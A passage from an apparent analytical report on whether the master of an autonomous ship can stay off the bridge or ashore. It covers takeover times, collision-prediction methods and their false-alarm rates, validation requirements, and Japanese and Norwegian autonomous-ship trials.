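At this closing speed, each extra minute of takeover time requires another half mile of warning. To allow for a ten-minute takeover, the alarm would have to sound when the ships were more than 7 miles apart. For a sleeping crew who need 20 minutes, it would have to sound at more than 12 miles. A ship's radar can often detect a large ship at that distance, but it may not pick up a small wooden fishing boat until it is much closer. Better prediction could also lengthen the warning.

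The calculation assumes that the system sounds the alarm immediately. If it first spends three minutes trying to resolve the encounter, only five remain, which leaves no margin for the nine masters who need five minutes. The system could gain time by slowing the ship as it sounds the alarm. If the ship could drop from 15 knots to 5 at once, the closing speed would fall to 20 knots and the time available would grow from 8 minutes to 12. A real ship loses speed gradually, so it would gain less, and slowing down could confuse the crew of another ship who expect it to hold its speed.

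A master may take over quickly enough in one encounter but far too slowly in another. A ship overtaking another with a speed difference of only 5 knots would take 48 minutes to close a gap of 4 miles. An operational envelope that lets the master sleep therefore needs to set limits on closing speed and detection distance as well as weather.

### In a cabin or at a remote operations centre

A remote master on duty at a console does not have to climb stairs before taking over. In the example above, this could save several minutes, and it is the clearest advantage of being ashore. The master may lose some of that time in understanding the situation.

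According to the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, remote operators lose "ship sense", which includes the feel of the ship's movement and the view outside. Cameras replace only part of it. In one simulator test the review describes, an operator with radar and a narrow camera view slowed down before turning sharply, which was safer than the manoeuvre chosen with radar alone. But the operator reported that with a full view from the bridge, they could have assessed the situation earlier and more effectively.

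The time needed also depends on how many ships the operator supervises. The review discusses a plan for one operator to supervise up to six ships in quiet open waters, giving each about ten minutes an hour. Each ship could then go unwatched for fifty minutes. If its alarm sounded at the end of that time, the operator would be at the console but might know little more about the traffic than a master who had just woken up. According to the review, current displays probably do not support effective monitoring of even one uncrewed ship.

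As long as the data link keeps working, a short delay matters mainly at close range. In two seconds, ships closing at 30 knots come about 30 metres nearer. That distance is negligible when they are 2 miles apart, but the same delay could cause an accident in a lock or alongside a quay. At long range, poor images are a bigger problem than delay because they can hide a small boat.

This assumes the remote master is on duty. A master asleep at home may be much further from the controls than one in a cabin, and may have to drive to the centre. The centre therefore needs someone at the console who is qualified to act without waiting for the master, just as a conventional ship has an officer of the watch.

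It is unclear whether a person takes over faster from a cabin on board or from a remote console. Wróbel and colleagues asked masters at sea about times they had been called, while Cheng and colleagues timed people who were already watching a screen. A fair comparison would time the same masters in the same encounters, starting once from a cabin and once from a console with several ships to watch.

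### Losing attention and losing skill

People who only watch a reliable system tend to stop paying close attention to it, a problem often called being "out of the loop". They may be awake and at the controls but still take a long time to notice that something is wrong.

Chan's doctoral thesis, *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (Newcastle University, 2024), reports a pilot study with 50 participants on a simulated bridge. During a 20-minute exercise, a gyrocompass fault gradually led the autopilot off course. Only 15 participants corrected the course, and 8 of those reacted before the off-track alarm sounded. Many of the 15 steered back by hand and then returned control to the same faulty autopilot. In another exercise, participants generally recognised a fault that did not involve automation.

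Chan acknowledges that some of the others might have noticed the drift if the exercise had gone on longer. A real watch lasts four hours, which gives an officer more time to notice a fault but also more time to become bored. The study gives reason not to assume that a person on the bridge will catch what the software misses. Alarms have limits too, since 35 of the 50 did not correct the course even though one sounded.

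Boredom had a less clear effect in the Trondheim experiment. Cheng and colleagues had participants monitor the ferry for either 5 or 30 minutes before the danger arose. The longer wait did not significantly change how quickly they took over. Unexpectedly, those who had waited 30 minutes handled the ferry better, more often keeping a safe distance from both boats after taking over. With so few participants, this may be chance, and half an hour is short compared with a night at sea.

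Loss of skill is a separate problem. Even an attentive master may hesitate or choose badly after months without handling the ship in traffic. Officers worry about this, but the experiments above cannot confirm it because they tested people over minutes or hours, and skills fade over weeks or months.

Younger officers may never acquire the skill. Konishi and colleagues expect newer seafarers on autonomous ships to have less skill and experience than their predecessors. Their sea time may not reflect the difference. One maritime professional whom Chan interviewed described a passage from Papua New Guinea to Panama on a single course, which counts as 28 days of sea time, and asked, "But what have you done but look out of the window?"

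A company could measure skill loss by timing its masters in the same simulated emergency before and after several months on a largely autonomous ship. It could also have them navigate manually at regular intervals, in waters the software could handle. Without such measurements, a T_MR set when the ship was new may be too short a few years later.

### The engineer on call as a precedent

On a ship with an unattended engine room, the duty engineer can already rest in a cabin and respond when an alarm sounds. Wróbel and colleagues compare this with an autonomous ship whose small crew need not monitor it constantly. The bridge equivalent is a conditional unmanned bridge, where nobody stands watch while defined low-risk conditions hold, although crew remain on board. *Learning to Swim*, a paper on ships' levels of autonomy, reports that the German project B0 | BZERO aims for a bridge that can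 go without a watch for eight hours.

The precedent shows that a ship can depend safely on someone who is not at the controls. This works for machinery because the system can measure temperatures and pressures, start a standby pump and identify which part has failed. Many faults develop slowly enough for the engineer to arrive in time, and if one develops too fast, the system can usually protect the engine by shutting it down.

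On the bridge, unlike in the engine room, much of the danger comes from outside the ship. Rødseth and colleagues note that software can model obstacles and weather but generally cannot predict what the person at the helm of another ship will do in a complex situation. The response deadline can therefore shrink without warning, for example when another crew misunderstands what the ship is doing during a close encounter.

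Shutting down is also a much better fallback for an engine than for a ship, because a ship cannot stop safely everywhere. An engine emergency can create an emergency for the master, since a ship without propulsion soon loses the ability to steer.

Rødseth and colleagues suggest their condition might permit, for example, leaving the bridge unmanned at night in good weather. If the crew were asleep and T_MR were 20 minutes, the condition would rule this out in most waters where ships can meet at 30 knots, unless the system could reliably detect every vessel while it was still more than 12 miles away. A master on call in a cabin could still deal with slower problems, such as a worsening forecast or a gradual loss of engine power. For fast encounters, the ship needs someone already at the controls, on board or ashore, or software that can handle them without help.

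## Whether automated prediction of danger could change the answer

A master on call in a cabin can handle a fast encounter only if the alarm sounds early enough. Software that recognised danger well in advance would let the master rest through more of the voyage, and an owner might argue that the master need not be on board at all. The strength of that argument depends on how far ahead the software can predict danger, how many dangers it misses and how often it raises false alarms.

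### What the systems take in and put out

Navigation already involves prediction. IMO's MASS Code includes the "projection of their future status" in its definition of situational awareness, meaning that whoever navigates should anticipate how the surroundings and the ship's systems will change. An officer does this by eye and with radar, while software can do it for every visible ship at once.

Radar gives the distance and direction of nearby objects, and successive echoes show how they are moving. Ships also report their identity, position, speed and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Large ships must carry AIS, but many small boats do not, so software that relies on it alone will miss them. Cameras can help to detect these boats. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* also lists lidar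 (which measures distance with laser light), sound detectors, weather instruments and underwater sensors. Data from the ship itself, such as rudder angle, propeller speed and engine temperature, can show that something on board is going wrong.

The software may use these inputs to forecast the track of each nearby ship, score the risk of each possible route, or estimate when its own ship will reach an operating limit. It can then alert a person, recommend a manoeuvre or slow the ship down by itself.

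Newer systems are designed to interpret what the cameras show. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to recognise hazards and choose a safe manoeuvre between an alert and a human override. Such a model might recognise smoke rising from a nearby boat, where radar would show only an echo.

### The basic calculation

Most collision warnings start from the closest point of approach. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to one's own ship, and **v** its velocity relative to one's own. The time until the ships are closest is

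t = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

and the distance between them at that moment is

d = |**r** + **v**t|.

The product **r** · **v** is negative while the ships are approaching each other, so t is positive. A negative t means they have already passed their closest point. If both ships have the same course and speed, **v** is zero and the distance between them stays constant, so there is no time of closest approach to calculate.

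Suppose a ship is heading north at 15 knots. Another ship, 6 miles ahead and 1 mile to the east, is heading south at 15 knots. With east first and north second, **r** is (1, 6) and **v** is (0, −30). Then **r** · **v** is −180 and |**v**|² is 900, so t is 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. The ships will then be 1 mile apart, so an alarm set to half a mile will not sound.

The calculation assumes that both ships will continue straight on, as *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (2024) notes. Suppose that after six minutes, when the ships are about 3 miles apart, the officer on the southbound ship decides that the two are meeting head-on. The collision regulations then require a turn to starboard, so the officer turns 40 degrees to starboard, towards the northbound ship's track. The same formula now gives a closest approach of less than 0.1 mile, or about 160 metres, in just under seven minutes.

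The formula was correct for the first six minutes because it described the ships' motion at the time. It indicated danger only after the turn, when the northbound ship had about two and a half minutes left before the ships were 2 miles apart. In practice the northbound ship would have less time, because a ship turns gradually and radar takes time to detect the change.

The formula also leaves out what the ship can do about the danger. A tug and a loaded tanker could have the same t and d, but the tanker would have to act much sooner. *A Proactive Decision Support Method for Ship Collision Awareness Incorporating Ship Maneuvering* (2025) therefore grades the stages of an encounter using the ship's manoeuvrability and the uncertainty of its operation. To be useful, a warning must leave time to act before the final stage, which robotics researchers call an inevitable collision state. *Ethical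 Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) describes this as a state where a collision will eventually follow whatever the machine does next.

### Predicting where other ships will go

A program can try to predict a ship's turn from how ships have moved in the past. *AIS-Based Vessel Trajectory Prediction Using Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Koo, Chang and Kim, 2026) describes a program that stores past tracks, each with what the ship did next. To make a forecast, it takes a ship's last 30 minutes of position, speed and course, finds the five most similar stored examples and produces a possible future track from each.

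Ships mostly cruise steadily, so an ordinary model may learn very little about rarer manoeuvres. During training, this program adds a track to its memory mainly when the existing memory predicts that track badly. The researchers tested the program on AIS data from three days in March 2023, covering 369 ships in the Gulf of Mexico and 55 in the New York Bight. In the Gulf of Mexico, its final position error was about half that of the best of six other methods.

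*Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (Alam, Rodrigues-Jr and Spadon, 2025) describes a system that turns forecasts of ships' tracks into collision warnings. For a given ship, the system finds all other vessels within twice the distance that ship has recently travelled. It forecasts all their tracks from the previous hour of movement, including acceleration and rate of turn. It then calculates how close the ships will come and flags any pair predicted to pass within 500 metres. The researchers trained and tested the system on 2,548 tanker tracks from the Gulf of St. Lawrence.

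The table gives the average distance between the forecast and actual positions at the end of each forecast. Koo and colleagues measured errors in fractions of a degree, so their figures are approximate conversions.

| Forecast | Koo and colleagues, Gulf of Mexico | Koo and colleagues, New York Bight | Alam and colleagues, Gulf of St. Lawrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.2 km | 0.4 km | – |
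| 20 minutes | 0.5 km | 0.8 km | – |
| 30 minutes | 0.9 km | 1.4 km | – |
| 1 hour | – | – | 1.5 km |
| 2 hours | – | – | 3.0 km |
| 3 hours | – | – | 5.0 km |

The shorter forecasts look accurate enough to be useful on a bridge, but Koo and colleagues counted only the best of the five guesses for each ship, and nobody on a bridge can tell in advance which guess will be right. An alarm that sounds whenever any of the five leads to danger will produce more false alarms, while one that uses only the most likely guess will miss more turns. The study also left out vessels shorter than 70 metres, including most of the fishing boats and yachts that a master would worry about.

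Alam and colleagues give one example of a warning, in which their system predicted that two ships would pass 226 metres apart in 101.6 minutes. That is ample time for a master to wake up, but the average error of a two-hour forecast is 13 times the predicted gap. With an error that large, the warning is good evidence that the ships will be in the same area but not that they will collide. An officer could reasonably respond by checking again in an hour. The researchers did not report how many dangerous encounters the system missed or how many of its warnings were false, and a company would need both figures before letting anyone leave the bridge.

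### Updating the risk during the voyage

A forecast track does not show how serious an accident would be, or whether avoiding one ship would put one's own ship on the rocks. Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, combine the two dangers in a risk model that a ship can consult repeatedly as it sails. The program works as follows:

1. It proposes a short leg of a route and calculates when the ship would reach several points along it.
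2. For each point, it collects the depth, the distance to shore, the weather, the traffic and the closest approach to the most threatening ship.
3. It feeds these into a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. The network estimates how likely a collision and a grounding are to have each of five levels of consequence, from negligible to catastrophic.
4. It gives the levels weights of 0, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1 for each kind of accident.
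5. It combines the two scores and rejects the leg if the total exceeds 0.15 at any of the points.

Among the remaining legs, the program favours routes that are short, low in risk and free of sharp turns. It combines the scores for collision, r_c, and grounding, r_g, with the formula

r = 1 − (1 − r_c)(1 − r_g).

For example, scores of 0.10 and 0.04 give a total of 0.136, which is just acceptable. If the other ship came closer and the collision score rose from 0.10 to 0.12, the total would be about 0.155 and the program would search for another route.

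Gezer and colleagues tested the program in a simulation of a 36-metre research vessel entering the Norwegian harbour of Kristiansund at about 6 knots. One risk calculation took 0.19 milliseconds, fast enough to finish the thousands of calculations needed for a new plan about every 17 seconds. The program also records the reasons for each score, so a master on board or ashore could see whether shallow water or another ship had ruled out a route.

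The scores rank routes but do not give the chance of an accident, because the researchers set the network's weights themselves and did not calibrate it with accident data. Taken literally, a limit of 0.15 would allow a point where the model gave a 15% probability of catastrophe and no other risk, which no master would knowingly accept. An owner could not use such a score to show that a ship was as safe as one with a conventional crew.

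The program also assumes that other ships will hold their course and speed. If one turns, the next plan accounts for it, but the master gets no more warning than the basic formula would have given. The program does not yet include the collision regulations, so it may plan to pass a ship on the wrong side. The researchers suggest adding the regulations to the network, since a manoeuvre that surprises another crew creates another risk.

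### Predicting that the ship is about to leave its limits

A warning before the ship leaves its operational envelope would give people time to prepare for the fallback state. Predicting when the ship will reach a directly measurable limit may take only simple arithmetic. If a ship needs 2 miles of visibility, has 5 and is losing half a mile every ten minutes, it will reach its limit in about an hour. The master could use that hour to get up, study the traffic and take over calmly, but would not have it if the ship met a sudden fog bank.

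Faults are harder to predict because they may not correspond to any single limit. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, look for behaviour unlike anything the ship does in normal operation. They use a digital twin, a software copy of the ship that receives the same data as the real one. One part of the twin uses the last 60 seconds of the ship's motion and controls to predict the next 60. A second part, trained only on normal sailing, reconstructs each predicted state. It does this badly for unfamiliar states, so a large error indicates that the ship is about to behave abnormally. The alarm threshold is the average training error plus three standard deviations.

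The researchers tested the method in simulation on a cargo ship, a container ship, a small uncrewed boat and two underwater vehicles. They introduced false position readings, extreme rudder movements and stronger currents for two minutes at a time. To compare vessels, they also adjusted the threshold until the system caught about 95% of the abnormal states. With false position readings, it then wrongly flagged 8% to 17% of the cargo ship's normal states, depending on the size of the errors, and 1% to 6% of those of the small boat and the underwater vehicles.

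Those rates are too high for an alarm that wakes someone. If the system checked the cargo ship once a second, even 8% would mean 288 false warnings an hour. Many would occur together, and software could merge these into one alarm, but the master would still get little sleep. The researchers also found that sharp turns within the normal range could look like faults, so an alarm might sound just as the ship turned hard to avoid a collision.

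The warning time is at most a minute. An autonomous navigation system could use it to slow down, and an operator already at the controls could use it to prepare, but a master in a cabin needs several minutes. Detecting unusual behaviour also doesn't establish whether a ship has left its envelope, because a ship can sail normally into an area with more traffic than its envelope allows, or behave unusually while within every limit. A ship would need one method to check its documented limits and another to look for faults that nobody listed.

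### Twenty minutes instead of eight

Earlier warning can make a large difference in the encounter at a closing speed of 30 knots, where the master has to act before the ships are 2 miles apart. An alarm at 6 miles leaves the master 8 minutes. If the system could warn reliably at 12 miles, the master would have 20 minutes.

With the earlier alarm's twenty minutes of warning, even the slowest master in the Polish survey would have ten minutes to spare, but a sleeping crew would have none. The master could therefore rest or work elsewhere on the ship, but it would not be safe for everyone to sleep.

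A longer warning is harder to make reliable because the forecast has more time to go wrong. When the ships are 12 miles apart, they are 24 minutes from meeting. In that time the other ship travels 6 miles, so an error of only 5 degrees in its estimated course moves its predicted position by half a mile. The other ship may also change course for reasons the software cannot detect, such as a new order from its owner or a pilot waiting at a different place.

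Good forecasting does not solve the separate problem of late detection, such as when radar first picks up a wooden boat at 3 miles. An operational envelope that relied on a 20-minute warning would have to exclude waters where such boats are common, or require the ship to slow down there.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers may be false

Even an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts if danger is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ship spends about 69 days at sea, or 10,000 ten-minute intervals, and that ten of those intervals contain a real danger. If the system detects 95% of the dangers and raises a false alarm in 1% of the safe intervals, it will give about 10 true alerts and 100 false ones.

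Although the system classifies 99% of all intervals correctly, only about one alert in eleven is real. The master would receive a false alert about every 17 hours. The system would also miss one danger in twenty, or roughly one every 139 days. A master might barely notice such a rare failure until it caused an accident.

The false alarm rate has a much larger effect on the result than one might expect:

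| False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | About 10 | About 10 | About half |
| 1% | About 10 | About 100 | About 9% |
| 8% | About 10 | About 800 | About 1% |

The company could reduce false alerts by raising the alarm threshold, but it would then miss more dangers. It could also respond to weak evidence in stages. The ship might first slow down slightly or point a camera at the other vessel, then alert an operator ashore, and wake the master only if the danger persisted. This would wake the master less often but use up part of the warning time, so it is much easier to do with a 20-minute warning than an 8-minute one.

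Crews already get too many alarms. In *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch (2025) surveyed 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships and analysed more than 40 million events from the machinery systems of 11 of those ships. Bridge officers said that only about a quarter of the ten most typical alarms required action, and that they read and quickly forgot roughly a third.

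The researchers counted 163 bridge alarms in 2 hours and 41 minutes during one night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar. The officers thought there had been between 50 and 70. They were navigating mainly by looking out of the windows, which worked in clear weather with two officers and two lookouts on watch, but a master alone in a cabin would have had only the alarms to rely on.

The same study weakens the comparison with the engineer on call. On five ships approved for unattended engine rooms, Schliemann-Haug and colleagues measured the share of nights without an alarm between ten in the evening and six in the morning. It was 17% or lower on three of the ships, and 62% and 70% on the other two. An engineer on the worst ship could expect an undisturbed night about twice a month. If the master's alarm sounded as often, being on call could be more tiring than standing a regular watch.

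Better maintenance can remove many of these alarms. During a week on one cruise ship, the researchers and the crew dealt with six of the ten most frequent alarms, and the owner later dealt with the other four. Some had simple causes, such as a tank that needed topping up or valves fitted the wrong way round. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports that a pilot project reduced one cruise ship's alarms by almost half in six months without new technology. False predictions about other ships will be harder to eliminate, because maintenance can't make other crews more predictable.

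### Whether dependable alerts make crews less attentive

People learn to ignore a system that gives false alarms, but they may rely too much on a dependable one, as some of the ferry officers in Aalberg's study did. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues documented the effect of false alarms but did not test whether crews became less attentive when nearly every alert was real.

An officer's loss of attention could outweigh an improvement in the software. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an old system misses 10% of dangers and an alert officer notices 80% of those. Together they overlook 2% of dangers. A new system misses only 5%, but the officer has learned to trust it and now notices only 20% of the dangers it misses. Together they overlook 4%.

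The available field evidence, however, suggests that navigation alerts do not make crews much less attentive. The ship insurer NorthStandard and the supplier Orca AI followed 139 container ships that used Orca AI's alerts over almost 11 million nautical miles. Riviera's *NorthStandard study demonstrates AI navigation support benefits* reports that severe close encounters fell by 22% within six months and by 52% within a year. If attentiveness had dropped that much, the number of encounters should have fallen more slowly or begun to rise again.

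The result is encouraging for alerts that support a crew on watch. It is weaker evidence for leaving the bridge empty, since officers were there to notice what the system missed. Close encounters are also much more common than collisions, and their number may fall because crews know someone is counting them. A longer study could check whether the benefit lasts and whether officers still find dangers the system doesn't report.

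Companies could measure attention directly by occasionally withholding an alert in a simulator and recording whether the officer notices the danger. They could also clearly separate time on watch from time off watch. Fraunhofer CML describes the B ZERO project's unmanned bridge as leaving officers free to do other work. This would at least make it clear that nobody is keeping a lookout, whereas an officer who is formally on watch but hardly paying attention gives a false sense of security. The system must then be good enough to work without the officer as a backup.

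### What prediction can and cannot change

Automated prediction is most useful to the person who keeps a continuous watch. In open water with little traffic, good detection and a long warning time could mean that no one needs to watch the sea constantly. The training convention's rule on the bridge watch would still have to change for ships with an officer on board.

Automated prediction could also give the master more freedom within the ship. If software could call the master as early and as dependably as an officer does, the master could remain on call without an officer on watch. A system that warned 20 minutes ahead would suit slow changes, such as worsening weather or a developing encounter in open water, better than the faster changes in a crowded strait.

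Better prediction could strengthen the case for letting the master of an uncrewed ship work ashore, but it would not exempt a crewed ship from the Code's rule on the master's presence. For example, software might forecast that an uncrewed ship will lose its data link in an hour and stop it in open water before it enters a narrow channel. It might also detect a failing engine early enough to order a tug.

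Some emergencies give almost no warning. Machinery data can reveal a bearing that is slowly overheating, but a fuel pipe can burst and spray oil onto a hot engine without any earlier sign. A sudden blackout can also stop the prediction system itself. When the cruise ship Viking Sky lost power, about 1,000 alarms sounded in its automation system within ten seconds, according to an investigation that Schliemann-Haug and colleagues cite. The crew then needed to find the cause and restart the engines rather than receive another warning.

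Automated prediction reduces the number of emergencies that need people on board, but even perfect prediction does not replace what those people do in the emergencies that remain. If the software gives an hour's notice of a fire, a crew can shut down the engine and prepare their hoses, while a ship with no one on board can only use the equipment its designers installed.

Prediction models can also have difficulty with events that are absent from their training data. The data used to train the forecasting model on tankers in the Gulf of St. Lawrence contain no examples of a fishing fleet hauling in its nets. A digital twin may detect that a situation is unfamiliar, but detection alone does not determine the right response. A master may not have seen the situation before either, but can ask another crew what they are doing or reason from a similar experience. Newer models that interpret images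 may narrow this difference, and companies should test them on unusual scenes to find out whether they do.

The human master remains legally responsible, and automated prediction may make the master's legal position harder. After a collision, an investigator could ask why the master ignored a warning that the system had recorded 20 minutes earlier, even if the previous ten had been false.

### The evidence needed to rely on prediction

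The MASS Code already describes the kind of test that would be needed. It defines validation as evidence that a ship and its systems are effective, dependable and safe in real operations, under normal, abnormal and adverse conditions. It also aims for the level of safety people expect of a conventional ship. Average forecasting errors do not show that a ship meets either standard.

A company would first have to show how rarely the system misses a danger. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 100, the company would need the system to detect about 300 real dangers without a miss. One miss would raise the number of dangers needed to about 470. At the invented rate of one danger per 1,000 ten-minute intervals, one ship would have to sail continuously for 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years, to meet 300 dangers. Twenty similar ships could meet that many in about three and a half months at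 sea.

Recorded traffic could speed this up, but useful cases are rare there too. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) found 49 critical encounters in about 30 gigabytes of AIS traffic data from the US coast in January 2019. If other months were similar, about six months of records would contain 300. AIS records also leave out boats that do not transmit, so they cannot replace tests with the ship's own radar and cameras.

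Collision warnings are hard to test because crews prevent most of the collisions a system is supposed to predict. If the software warns of a collision and the officer then turns, the ships' safe passing does not show that the warning was false. Researchers would have to reconstruct what would have happened without the turn. To find dangers the system missed, they would also have to check periods when no alarm sounded, ideally by having independent experts review the radar and camera recordings without knowing what the system had predicted.

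Showing that fewer accidents happen takes much more sailing. Suppose, again using an invented figure, that comparable crewed ships have one serious collision or grounding per 5 million nautical miles. A new ship type would need to sail about 15 million miles without such an accident to show with 95% confidence that its accident rate was no higher. The 139 ships in the NorthStandard study would together take about 16 months to cover that distance, and a single ship would take about 190 years.

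Showing that automation reduces rarer kinds of harm takes even more distance. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* calculated that automated trucks would have to travel 2.6 million miles without a crash to show a safety benefit over human drivers at 99% confidence, but 241 million miles without a death. Ships have different accident rates, so these figures don't apply to them, but the same difficulty does. A shipping company can learn within months whether its ships have fewer close encounters, but may need decades to learn whether fewer people die.

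Risk models can combine evidence from smaller tests. *Quantitative risk assessment and risk control measure definition* (Yildiz, Burmeister and Constapel, 2025), written for the B ZERO project, compares attended and unattended bridges by tracing how individual failures could lead to an accident, using probabilities from existing literature. Such a model can identify which failures matter most and where to focus testing, but its estimate of the overall risk can be no more reliable than those probabilities.

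Accurate prediction alone would not justify removing the master from a ship with people on board, because someone would still have to lead them in a fire or an evacuation. For an uncrewed ship on a particular route, a flag state could reasonably accept a master ashore if the operator showed that warnings allow more time than the slowest measured takeover needed, that the system misses very few dangers in independent tests with small boats and failed sensors, and that the ship can reach a safe state without its shore link or main power. The operator should then collect accident and near-miss data for as long as the ship sails. After a major software update, it could replay the recorded dangers through the new version, but it would also need new trials to look for failures that the recordings cannot reveal.

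## Where the master is on ships now in trial or service

So far there is little evidence from ships in operation, and much of it comes from ships with a crew. The best-known autonomous cargo ships and ferries still carry people on the bridge, even when their backers call them crewless. The clearest example of a vessel in operation that is controlled from shore with nobody aboard is a 24-metre inspection vessel.

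The MASS Code has had little influence on these arrangements because it covers larger cargo ships on international voyages, and the ships that have gone furthest sail domestic routes, carry passengers or are too small. Of the five main projects compared here, only an ore carrier still at the study stage would clearly fall within the Code. National authorities have had to decide on the other projects under their own rules.

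### Japan's MEGURI 2040 ships

The Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charitable foundation, launched the MEGURI 2040 programme in 2020 to relieve a shortage of seafarers and reduce accidents caused by human error. The foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) reports that all four of the programme's current ships have passed government inspection.

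| Ship | Type | Route | Government certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia Dream Seto | Ferry for up to 500 passengers | Shin-Okayama to the island of Shodoshima | December 2025 |
| Genbu | Container ship, 135 metres | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops between | January 2026 |
| Hokuren Maru No. 2 | Vehicle and trailer carrier, 174 metres | Kushiro to Hitachi, about 1,600 km for the round trip | February 2026 |
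| Mikage | Container ship, 65 metres | Kobe to Nagoya | March 2026 |

In August, The Nippon Foundation (2026) said all four ships were operating commercially with support from two shore centres, one of them in a trailer that a lorry can tow away from a disaster.

The Nippon Foundation says the ships navigate at "Level 4", a term borrowed from self-driving cars for a system that needs no human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. Its *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) goes further and credits Hokuren Maru No. 2 with "fully crewless operations".

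Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), however, says in its announcement of the ferry's certificate, *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025), that seafarers are always on board for now. They handle radio communication and watch for the lights and shapes that other ships display to show, for example, that they are fishing or cannot manoeuvre. The software detects other ships, plans a route around them and steers.

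The classification society ClassNK is similarly cautious. MarineLink's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026) reports that Genbu received the notation "AUTO-Nav2(All)". Yamada, in *MEGURI2040においてNKが実施した審査・検査の概要*, a presentation on ClassNK's inspections, says the 2 stands for conditional autonomy under human supervision. Only a 3 would mean that people need not normally intervene. A press release can therefore call Genbu Level 4 even though its class certificate says level 2, because the two scales measure different things. The class notation is the better guide to whether the ship needs a crew.

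The shore centres assist the crew. They can monitor the engine and plan routes. A ship under way changes course when a centre sends it a new route, according to *Taking the Lead in Autonomous Navigation*, an article on Nippon.com. On 27 March 2026, the fixed centre supported both Genbu and the ferry while Genbu docked itself in Tokyo.

### What the Japanese government required

Japan amended its ship safety regulations from June 2025, without waiting for the MASS Code to become binding. The amended regulations apply to passenger ferries as well as cargo ships. They also cover small craft, since the category for ships with autonomous navigation excludes only boats under three metres with very weak engines.

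MLIT's *自動運航船の安全基準・検査方法* (Safety Standards and Inspection Methods for Autonomous Ships, 2025) treats navigation as a joint task of the system and the crew. The owner must document who does what. The crew must be able to override the system at any time, and the owner must define how long a handover takes and which dangers the system can handle during it. The risk assessment must consider a user who responds late because of sleep or illness.

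Two further conditions keep the shore centre in a supporting role and in effect require people on board. If the data link fails for long enough to create an unacceptable risk, those on board must be able to do all the necessary deck and engine work. Someone on board must also be able to take back control of any remotely operated equipment immediately.

In *自動運航船の検査方法の概要*, a summary of how autonomous ships are inspected, the official Midorikawa explains that the owner first tests the software in simulated encounters, some based on past accidents, and has experts assess the results. The ship then receives a certificate as an "early-stage" autonomous ship, with people involved in every task the system performs. It qualifies as an autonomous ship only after further inspection in service.

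MLIT's *第５回自動運航船検討会（議事概要）* (2025), the minutes of a June 2025 meeting of the government's advisory committee, records a comment that the project should pause or add staff if seafarers became overworked or safety problems appeared. The ministry promised to monitor the ships and act if necessary. It also said that seafarers would need a separate training confirmation for each ship because the systems differ, so a master who moved from Genbu to Mikage would have to train again.

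The rules should eventually produce a useful operating record. Masters or owners must report certain defects even when no accident follows, including cases where the system left its operating limits without detecting it or failed to alert the crew to take over. MLIT can publish its findings. It also scheduled for 5 August 2026 an interim report on how the technology had changed crews' workload, according to its meeting notice, *第６回「自動運航船検討会」を開催します* (2026).

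### A fire drill with a smaller crew

The most informative result from Genbu so far comes from fire drills that tested whether a crew of six could cope, instead of the eight or nine people who normally sail on the ship. Sakurai's presentation on the experiment, *船上の減員体制を想定した機関室火災対応訓練*, describes the drills, which took place on 29 October 2025 while the ship was berthed in the port of Tokuyama.

The master took overall command, counted the crew, called the coast guard and warned nearby ships. The chief mate directed the work at the scene, others shut doors and ventilation dampers, and the chief engineer prepared to flood the engine room with carbon dioxide. The target was a simulated gas release within ten minutes of the alarm. The six took 7 minutes 27 seconds on the first attempt and one second longer on the second, when they checked more strictly that everyone was safe.

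For a third drill, the organisers added an injured engineer who had stopped answering calls. The crew had to search for him or her while fighting the fire, and they took 11 minutes 32 seconds. The log records neither a headcount before the gas release nor an order to release it. In a real fire, releasing the gas without a headcount could kill anyone still in the engine room. Sakurai reports that directing the rescue and the firefighting together had overstretched the people in command, and suggests equipment that would physically prevent such mistakes.

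This was a single drill on a moored ship, with experienced seafarers from elsewhere in the project on hand to help, but it is unusually direct evidence about what a master does in an emergency. It supports having someone on board to take command, but shows that a master's presence cannot make up for too small a crew. If a shore centre had called the coast guard and kept the headcount, the master might have been free to direct the crew. The project could test that by repeating the third drill with the centre taking part.

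### Yara Birkeland

The container ship Yara Birkeland would be a strong candidate for moving the master ashore if a short and closely watched route were enough. It carries fertiliser from a factory at Porsgrunn in southern Norway to the port of Brevik. Yara, the fertiliser company that owns the ship, says the voyage is 11 nautical miles and takes about an hour. The route stays close to the coast, in an area that a vessel traffic service monitors, according to gCaptain.

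The plan has nevertheless been delayed repeatedly. In 2021, the technology company Kongsberg expected the *Yara Birkeland* to be certified as autonomous after two years of testing. The ship completed a fully autonomous voyage under human supervision in March 2023. Around that time, Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning* reported that the ship still had a crew and that the project manager hoped to make it autonomous within another two years.

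The ship still had a bridge crew in February 2026. Two years earlier, Kongsberg had explained that people remained on the bridge at all times to comply with the law. By then the crew had fallen from five to three, and a technician was due to leave next.

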